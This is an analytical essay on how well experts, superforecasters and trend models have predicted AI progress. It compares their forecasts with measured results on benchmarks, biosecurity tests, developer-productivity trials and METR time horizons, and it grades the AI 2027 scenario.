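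Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a great deal, so its good results came from other questions.

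Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was much more than choosing between the groups did. But there was only weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat extrapolating the trend. Forecasters can still be useful for AI, because extrapolating a trend can't predict a break in it, but a planner should know what the trend implies before paying for anyone's judgment.

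### Does accuracy show whose fears to trust?

The organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run dangers deserved more trust. If the people who forecast benchmarks and hydrogen prices well also agreed about the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, planners could give their view more weight. This would have been valuable because *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants disagreed much more about AI risks than about near-term AI results.

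The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The test could easily have missed a weak relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or larger to be significant at the 5% level. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions. If it accounted for half of the variation, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14 and would not be significant. A strong relationship is unlikely, though, and these results don't justify dismissing either the worried or the unworried participants as bad forecasters.

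Skill at judging how fast a score will rise may be unrelated to insight into whether a very capable AI system would be dangerous. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. One answer will provide little evidence about extinction, but the 2030 questions will at least test forecasts made eight years ahead.

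### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues describe its 339 experts as 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

Participants have more incentive to answer carefully than respondents in most surveys. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of answers and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the experts first approached but only 8% of those who answered. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the original list, the main results hardly changed. Forecasts also differed little among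 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

For most numerical questions, panellists give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile, so half of outcomes should fall outside even a calibrated panellist's range. Because nobody states the 1st or 99th percentile, researchers can't use these forecasts to calculate a surprise index or check whether panellists allow enough for extreme outcomes.

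Murphy and colleagues published in November 2025, before the outcomes of any questions were known. The institute's later posts compare results with the median forecasts but don't count how many results fell within the forecast ranges. So far, these comparisons provide evidence about the accuracy of the panel's median forecasts but almost no evidence about whether its ranges were the right width.

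Some questions also ask panellists to forecast opinions, such as which of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) the panel will choose in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected that it had misdescribed these answers. A forecast of the panel's vote is close to a forecast of AI progress only if the panellists expect one another to judge that progress accurately.

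### The panel's forecasts against results

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with results in October 2026. The table combines that comparison with the institute's own figures. All the forecasts are medians. The revenue forecast comes from superforecasters and the others come from experts, except the work forecast, which Todd describes as what most forecasters expected.

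| Quantity | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Work assisted by generative AI | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
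| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Four of the five results have already passed the forecast, and the fifth, the time horizon, had almost reached it with more than seven months to go. But people chose which comparisons to publish, and most were made before the deadline, which favours cases where progress was faster than expected. The panel has also forecast quantities that change more slowly, such as the share of junior staff among technology companies' new hires, which the experts expected to stay near 7% until 2040.

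The FrontierMath forecast is the clearest error. Only 23% of experts had a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030, so AI passed most experts' central forecasts more than four years before the end of the period. We can't say how many were surprised without knowing their 75th percentiles.

The LiveCodeBench Pro result looks almost as bad, but the hard set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five. The experts had forecast 14%, or about two problems, so they were off by three. Chance alone could move a score on 15 problems by about 12 percentage points. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025,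 which would be eight problems and is much harder to attribute to chance.

When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, panellists knew that the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was little more than double that. While the survey was still open, METR published a measurement that nearly reached the experts' median. The superforecasters' median of 3.5 hours was no better.

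The work forecast was too low for a different reason. The organisers had told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024, but the researchers who produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If Todd's figures are for the same quantity, forecasters expected the share to double in about a year, but it grew by about 40% from the revised starting point. Their forecast was still too low because they started from 2%. The starting figure is so uncertain that the measurements can't really show whether the forecasts were wrong.

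Company leaders expect much faster progress than the panel does. According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of the top companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Todd judges that such leaders have been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. This is one writer's impression, since company leaders rarely state ranges that anyone could score. It suggests that planners could use the leaders' forecasts as the early end of a range, although the leaders also have a commercial reason to sound confident.

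### One panellist's scorecard

Todd also scored five personal forecasts, most of them for the end of 2026.

| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Inside Todd's range? |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | No, too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | No, too low |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 6 hours (range about 5 to 9) | Yes, so far |
| Work assisted by AI (end of 2025) | Not listed | Yes |
| Combined revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion | Yes, so far |

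Two misses in five suggest overconfidence only if the forecasters expected misses to be rare. If these were the panel's usual 50% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three misses. If they were 90% ranges, the chance of two or more misses would be about 8%, assuming independence. The two misses are final because AI has already passed those ranges, but there could be more by the end of the year if the time horizon passes 9 hours or revenue ends below its range.

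The sizes of the errors are more informative than their number. Todd forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025. Most of the panel had expected even lower scores than Todd. His critics had dismissed the case for human-level AI by 2030 as hype, but he was too cautious about the two benchmarks and possibly too optimistic about revenue.

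Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, Todd expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points. When AI improves steadily, low scores tend to multiply by a similar factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. This pattern doesn't hold as scores approach 100%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

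One panellist can't represent all 339 panellists, especially one who follows AI for a living and chose to publish the results. The scorecard is more useful for explaining the errors than for estimating the panel's surprise rate. The midpoint between two trends is a reasonable central forecast, but the range around it should include both trends.

### Superforecasters have caught up

When the panel began, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, as they had in the tournament. By spring 2026, they expected faster progress than experts on several questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

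The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panellists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate how important AI would be by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Superforecasters seem to have responded more strongly to the past year's results. That might mean they are better at learning from errors, or only that they had started further from what the evidence supported.

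The groups also disagreed about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of how accurately AI systems predict events. Superforecasters gave a median of 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. By July 2026, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A tie doesn't yet settle when AI will beat them, but the result was closer to the superforecasters' date than to the other two.

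Many superforecasters who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects their reasons. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, so comparing it with AI scores on newer questions requires a statistical adjustment. Many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. Because the organisers test several systems every two weeks, one may eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in this conclusion because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objections are sound. A forecaster who accepts them can predict the benchmark result correctly while expecting much less from AI than the date suggests.

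### How much wider the panel is than its members

The panel's most useful number for a planner may be the share of variance that comes from experts' own uncertainty rather than their disagreement with one another. Murphy and colleagues pool the forecasts by fitting a distribution to each expert's percentiles and averaging the distributions. The variance of the pooled distribution is the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of their means. The first term, the experts' own uncertainty, accounts for 49% of the total, so the pooled standard deviation is √(1/0.49), or about 1.43, times that of a typical expert.

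The ranges given earlier for two of the panel's questions are consistent with this. The middle half of the pooled forecast is 1.44 times as wide as the typical individual's for work hours assisted by AI in 2030, and 1.38 times as wide for sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The ratio is smaller for nearer dates. In the forecasts of work hours for 2025, individual uncertainty made up 65% of the variance, which gives a ratio of 1.24. Disagreement among experts grows faster than their individual uncertainty as they forecast further ahead.

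That disagreement also can mean that individual experts are surprised more often than their own forecasts imply. Suppose that the pooled distribution is well calibrated, that all the distributions are normal, that the experts' are equally wide, and that no expert knows better than the others where the result will fall. If the pooled standard deviation is 1 and each expert's is 0.7, an expert's 90% range extends 1.15 on either side of their best guess. The experts' best guesses have a variance of 0.51, so the difference between a guess and the result has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.51), or about 1.23. The expert's 90% range would then contain the result only 65% of the time, and a 50% range only 30% of the time.

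A surprise rate of 35% for 90% ranges is within the three to six misses in ten that results from other fields suggest. But the 35% is an estimate that depends on the pool being calibrated, not a measurement. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated distributions produces a miscalibrated one. So if the pool is calibrated, the individual experts are overconfident, but it could instead be that the experts are calibrated and the pool is too wide. The 2025 benchmark survey is some evidence that the individual experts are calibrated, since 81% of their 80% ranges contained the result, but it covered only five results in one year.

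A planner who has to choose now should probably use the pooled range, because a range that is too narrow usually does more harm to a safety plan than one that is somewhat too wide. The extra width helps most with moderate errors. If an expert's best guess is at the centre of the pool, a result at the 95th percentile of the expert's own distribution falls at about the 87th percentile of the pooled one, and a result at the 99th falls at about the 95th. Planners should trust the far ends of the pooled range less than the middle, because panellists never state those values, which depend instead on the curves that the analysts fit.

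Pooling also does not correct a bias the experts share. If nearly everyone's FrontierMath forecast is too low, the pooled forecast will also be too low.

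## Predicting experiments and dangerous capabilities

Beyond benchmark scores, a developer deciding how to guard against biological weapons needs to know whether AI can already give an amateur useful help in a laboratory and, if it can't, when it will. Several groups have asked experts to predict the results of tests and experiments that are more relevant to such decisions than benchmarks are.

### The virology test

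According to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the dangers of large language models between December 2024 and February 2025. One question was when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected this to happen after 2030. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top virologists.

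These are median dates, and someone with a median of 2032 might still have given 2025 a small chance. But a planner who relied on the typical date would have expected at least five years of lead time between starting to prepare a safeguard and the arrival of the capability it guards against, when in fact there was almost none.

AI had probably also reached a second of the study's thirteen capabilities, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats. Most participants expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. As with the researchers' milestones, early arrivals become apparent before late ones, and some of the other eleven forecasts may turn out to be too early.

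Participants also estimated how dangerous these capabilities would be. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

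The experts' median risk was lower for an AI that enables half of non-experts to make a live virus (1.25%) than for one that does well on a written test (1.5%), which is odd because the first seems at least as dangerous. If every expert had rated the first as riskier, its median would have been higher, so the estimates are probably too rough to distinguish 1.25% from 1.5%. The fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is more meaningful, though it still reflects opinions about a hypothetical case.

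### An error about the present

The experts didn't know that while they were answering the survey, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, was already testing AI systems on the virology questions. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so the capability either existed during the survey or arrived within a few months of it. The experts were therefore wrong mainly about how good AI already was, rather than about how fast it would improve.

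The forecasters also had to guess how good the virologists were. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran the study that set the virologist baseline only after seeing the forecasts. Some forecasters may have been right about AI but overestimated the virologists.

A forecast of when AI will reach some level combines an estimate of its current level with an estimate of how fast it will improve. If the errors in these estimates are independent and each has a standard deviation equivalent to two years of progress, the forecast has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 years. A perfect test of today's systems would reduce this to two years and remove any bias in the estimate of the current level. In the virology case that bias exceeded five years, so testing first would have helped far more than widening the forecast's range.

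Outdated starting points also caused errors in the forecasts of hacking scores, revenue and AI-assisted work described earlier. This kind of surprise is unusually easy to prevent, because someone only has to measure current levels and tell the forecasters the result.

Testing has limits, however. Outsiders can't test a model a company hasn't released. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A written test may also measure something other than the danger planners care about.

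### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a more practical test between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading LLMs without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

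Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
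| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Only four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the tasks. That result is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so the overall forecast of 27% was clearly too high and the superforecasters' 16% probably was too. The 12% forecast for the internet-only group could be right, since five of its 76 members succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

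The trial is less informative about how much AI helped. Its 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 that the forecasters' medians imply. People with LLMs also completed more of the intermediate steps, 21 of the 22 that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks gives an estimated ratio of about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the forecasters were wrong about how many beginners would succeed with AI's help, but may have only somewhat overestimated how much it would help.

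The virologists seem to have been wrong mostly about beginners. They made the highest forecasts for both groups, but expected AI to add the least in relative terms. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. But the forecaster groups were small, and their differences were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues resampled the answers, superforecasters still had the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples.

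The same forecasters gave a median 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. They answered after o3 had passed the virology test, which experts had said would raise their estimates to 1.5%. The second panel had different members and more superforecasters, so the lower figure doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. But planners shouldn't assume that experts will change their minds as much as they said they would. The institute plans to ask the original participants again.

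Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again three months later, after they had learned the result. Their median risk estimate fell to 0.2%. They also predicted that if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, 7% of the people with LLMs would succeed, and half of their answers were between 6% and 7.5%. With 77 people, only five successes would fall in that range, and the chance of getting exactly five is about 18% even if the true rate is 7%. The forecasters now agree far more closely than a trial of this size could justify, and they may be relying too much on a result from 2025.

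### Experienced programmers

Experts expected too much from AI by an even clearer margin in an experiment run by METR. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

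The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Thirty-four economists predicted a 39% cut, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted a 38% cut. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so even its lower end is far from all three forecasts.

The economists and machine-learning experts gave single numbers, not ranges, and had fairly weak incentives. Most could earn up to $50, minus a penalty that grew with the square of the error, so someone who predicted a 38% cut would still have received about $20.

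The programmers were much better at comparing tasks than at judging AI's overall effect. Their predicted times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. Shifting all their forecasts by the same amount would therefore have removed much of the error.

Using the tools didn't correct the programmers' bias. After the study, they still thought AI had made them 20% faster, misjudging their own recent work by about 40 percentage points. Like the virology forecasts, this was a mistake about the present that only measurement revealed, so asking users how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for an experiment.

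The result applies to a narrow setting, in which programmers used AI models from early 2025 on large, old projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues think AI might have greatly sped up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, recalls holding back tasks that seemed important or daunting, to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. If others did the same, the trial left out some of the work where AI helped most.

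### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) but called them unreliable. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

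These estimates are probably too low, because AI had become so useful that some programmers avoided working without it. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was banned. It was also hard to record the time spent on a task when people did other work while waiting for an AI agent (METR, 2026).

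The original forecast of a 24% cut is well inside the new interval for returning programmers, and the machine-learning experts' forecast of 38% is at its edge. Both forecasts were badly wrong for the tools of early 2025 but may have been roughly right for those available within a year. A planner who assumed after the first trial that AI would be of little use to experienced programmers could soon have been underestimating it.

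METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Claude models chosen at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids the problem of withheld tasks, but it measures the gain over an older model rather than over no AI.

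Without such experiments, forecasts of AI's usefulness are hard to score. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent thought AI had doubled the value of their work and expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 by March 2027. If METR surveys them again next year, it can check whether their answers are consistent, but they could be wrong both times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains.

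### Two other scored predictions

Students also overestimated AI's help before they had used it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students in the control group predicted AI would raise their own test score by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured effect was 3.9 points. Students in the other group, most of whom had used AI in the first session, predicted 3.0 points. Direct experience seems to have corrected the students' expectations, but it did not correct those of METR's programmers. Perhaps this is because people can more easily tell whether they can answer a test question than whether a two-hour task took twenty minutes longer.

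*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave 25 experts in language processing pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had worked better in published experiments. Guessing would be right half the time. An AI system was right 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a large margin. So experts find it hard to predict experiments in their own field, even when general enthusiasm or scepticism about AI can't affect their answers.

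### Why one correction won't work

A planner who knew only about the virology test would move every forecast several years earlier, which would have made the predictions of the laboratory and programming trials worse, while one who knew only about the trials would move every forecast later. Averaging the errors might suggest no correction, which would leave all three forecasts wrong.

The errors follow a rough pattern. Experts underestimated how well AI would do by itself on a written test, and Epoch AI's survey respondents similarly underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its biological risk level. But experts overestimated what people would achieve with AI's help. A planner could therefore forecast separately when AI will pass a test and how long it will then take to become useful to someone in practice. The experts seem to have predicted too late a date for passing the test and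 too short a delay afterward. Their forecast of when the real danger will arrive might be more accurate than either estimate, but only because the two errors happen to offset each other.

The pattern isn't reliable enough to justify a fixed adjustment to forecasts. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, which depends on people finding AI useful. The trial results also apply only to the models tested. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the laboratory work ended, and companies had released newer models by then. When AI does less in a trial than experts expected, it is safer to treat the result as a sign that the danger is delayed by an unknown length of time than as evidence that it won't arrive.

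Shifting a forecast makes sense only when similar forecasts have repeatedly missed in the same direction. The virology test and the trials don't show that pattern, so it is better to test current systems often and allow for errors in either direction.

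## Trend models and written scenarios

Experts misjudged the laboratory and programming trials partly because they had few comparable results to extrapolate. A statistical model can replace judgment where a long series of results exists. Extending the current trend matched or beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, and statistical models gave better ranges for energy costs than experts did. So results might fall outside a trend model's range less often than outside people's ranges.

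### How a time-horizon forecast works

The best-known trend line for AI comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and then had AI models attempt them. For each model they fitted a curve for the chance of success *p*:

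*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which implies a constant doubling time. They estimated that time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon but affect the slope less.

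The forecast extends the trend line, which reaches 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the paper's 80% range.

### What the error band leaves out

A two-year range is narrow for an event three to five years away. Kwa and colleagues obtained it by repeating the fit thousands of times with different fitting choices and different samples of tasks, attempts and models. The range shows how precisely past results determine the trend line, but every repetition assumes that the trend will continue. It leaves out future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, which together Kwa and colleagues consider the larger part of their uncertainty.

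The trend did change. In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about one hour. Twenty months later, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table shows what someone starting from one hour would have forecast.

| Assumed doubling time | Forecast for 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 240 days (slow end of the 95% interval) | 6 hours |
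| Seven months | 7 hours |
| 166 days (fast end) | 13 hours |
| 143 days (fitted to 2024 models only) | 19 hours |

Uncertainty about the starting point is not enough to explain the gap. The upper end of METR's interval for the best model of March 2025 was 94 minutes, and doubling that every 166 days still gives only 20 hours.

The one-hour figure from the old task set and the 27-hour figure from the new one are only roughly comparable, because the tasks had changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones.

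Kwa and colleagues had seen signs of the faster trend. OpenAI's o3 model was well above the long-run line, further than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006), and they noted that if the recent pace continued, models would reach the 167-hour horizon in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in that pace because it rested on only seven models. This is a usual difficulty when a trend changes slope, because the old forecast is already far off by the time there are enough results to confirm the change.

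An error in the slope also matters more than an error in the starting level. If every horizon is twice as long as METR estimates, the forecast is wrong by a factor of two at every date. But if a forecaster assumes a doubling time of 7 months and the true one is 3.6, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2^(*t*(1/3.6 − 1/7)) after *t* months, which doubles about every seven months.

### How much of the change comes from the tasks

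METR's choice of tasks affects how fast time horizons appear to grow, as well as how long they are. When METR (2026) added 73 tasks and removed 15 in January, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024. The estimated horizons of two early GPT-4 models dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper without any new progress. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

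Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for failed attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

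Another worry is that equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated difficulty from how 26 AI systems performed on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have made progress look too fast while the leading models were moving from 3 minutes to 30, between GPT-4 in early 2023 and o1 in late 2024. It can't explain the growth since then, because equal steps above 30 minutes are about equally hard.

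### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Progress also sped up on a measure that doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves for each of four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. It fitted each curve to the early results, checked the curve's predictions mainly over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test.

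For three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 with a jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. Curves that fit past data similarly can differ greatly a few years ahead, and an uncertainty band around one curve doesn't account for the possibility that another is right.

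The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. The other three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which developers can train on more easily because a computer can check the answers.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best index score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Later scores were above even this faster trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. Two models released in the same month are too few to establish another change of slope, but the first results from reasoning models were also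 too few to establish one.

Both trends describe tests, so even a good forecast of test scores may not accurately predict how well a model does useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested those two models and four others on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from index scores with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

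Some of that gap may come from whose time is counted. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, and that AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If the companies' figures are based on experienced staff, this difference in speed could explain much of the 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied, which a constant difference in speed between two groups of people wouldn't explain.

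### Reacting to a steeper slope

Forecasters who expected the trend to steepen were sometimes wrong too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, perhaps fast enough to reach an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of between two and four hours, depending on the version of METR's tasks used.

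Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November, METR reported the same tenfold rate, equivalent to a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 show how hard it is to judge a new result. The January forecast had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, which left little room to measure a more capable model. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra then raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

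METR's November figure of 27 hours would be at about the 58th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and far below the revised one. It is too early to score either forecast, because the new tasks are different and the year isn't over, but so far the January one looks better.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI progress step by step, with checkable numbers. In the story, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened.

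They express each result as a pace multiplier. A value of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, an AI company in the scenario reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the pace is roughly one third.

| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
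|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

Across all the quantities, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the grouped figure is the better guide. In July 2026, after more results had come in, they revised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

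One entry also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve, which contained an error.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

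This scenario is the main counterexample to the idea that forecasters always underestimate AI. Anyone who had planned by it would have expected progress sooner than it came on most measures, though not on revenue. It is a weaker counterexample than it seems because it describes a most likely storyline rather than a median forecast.

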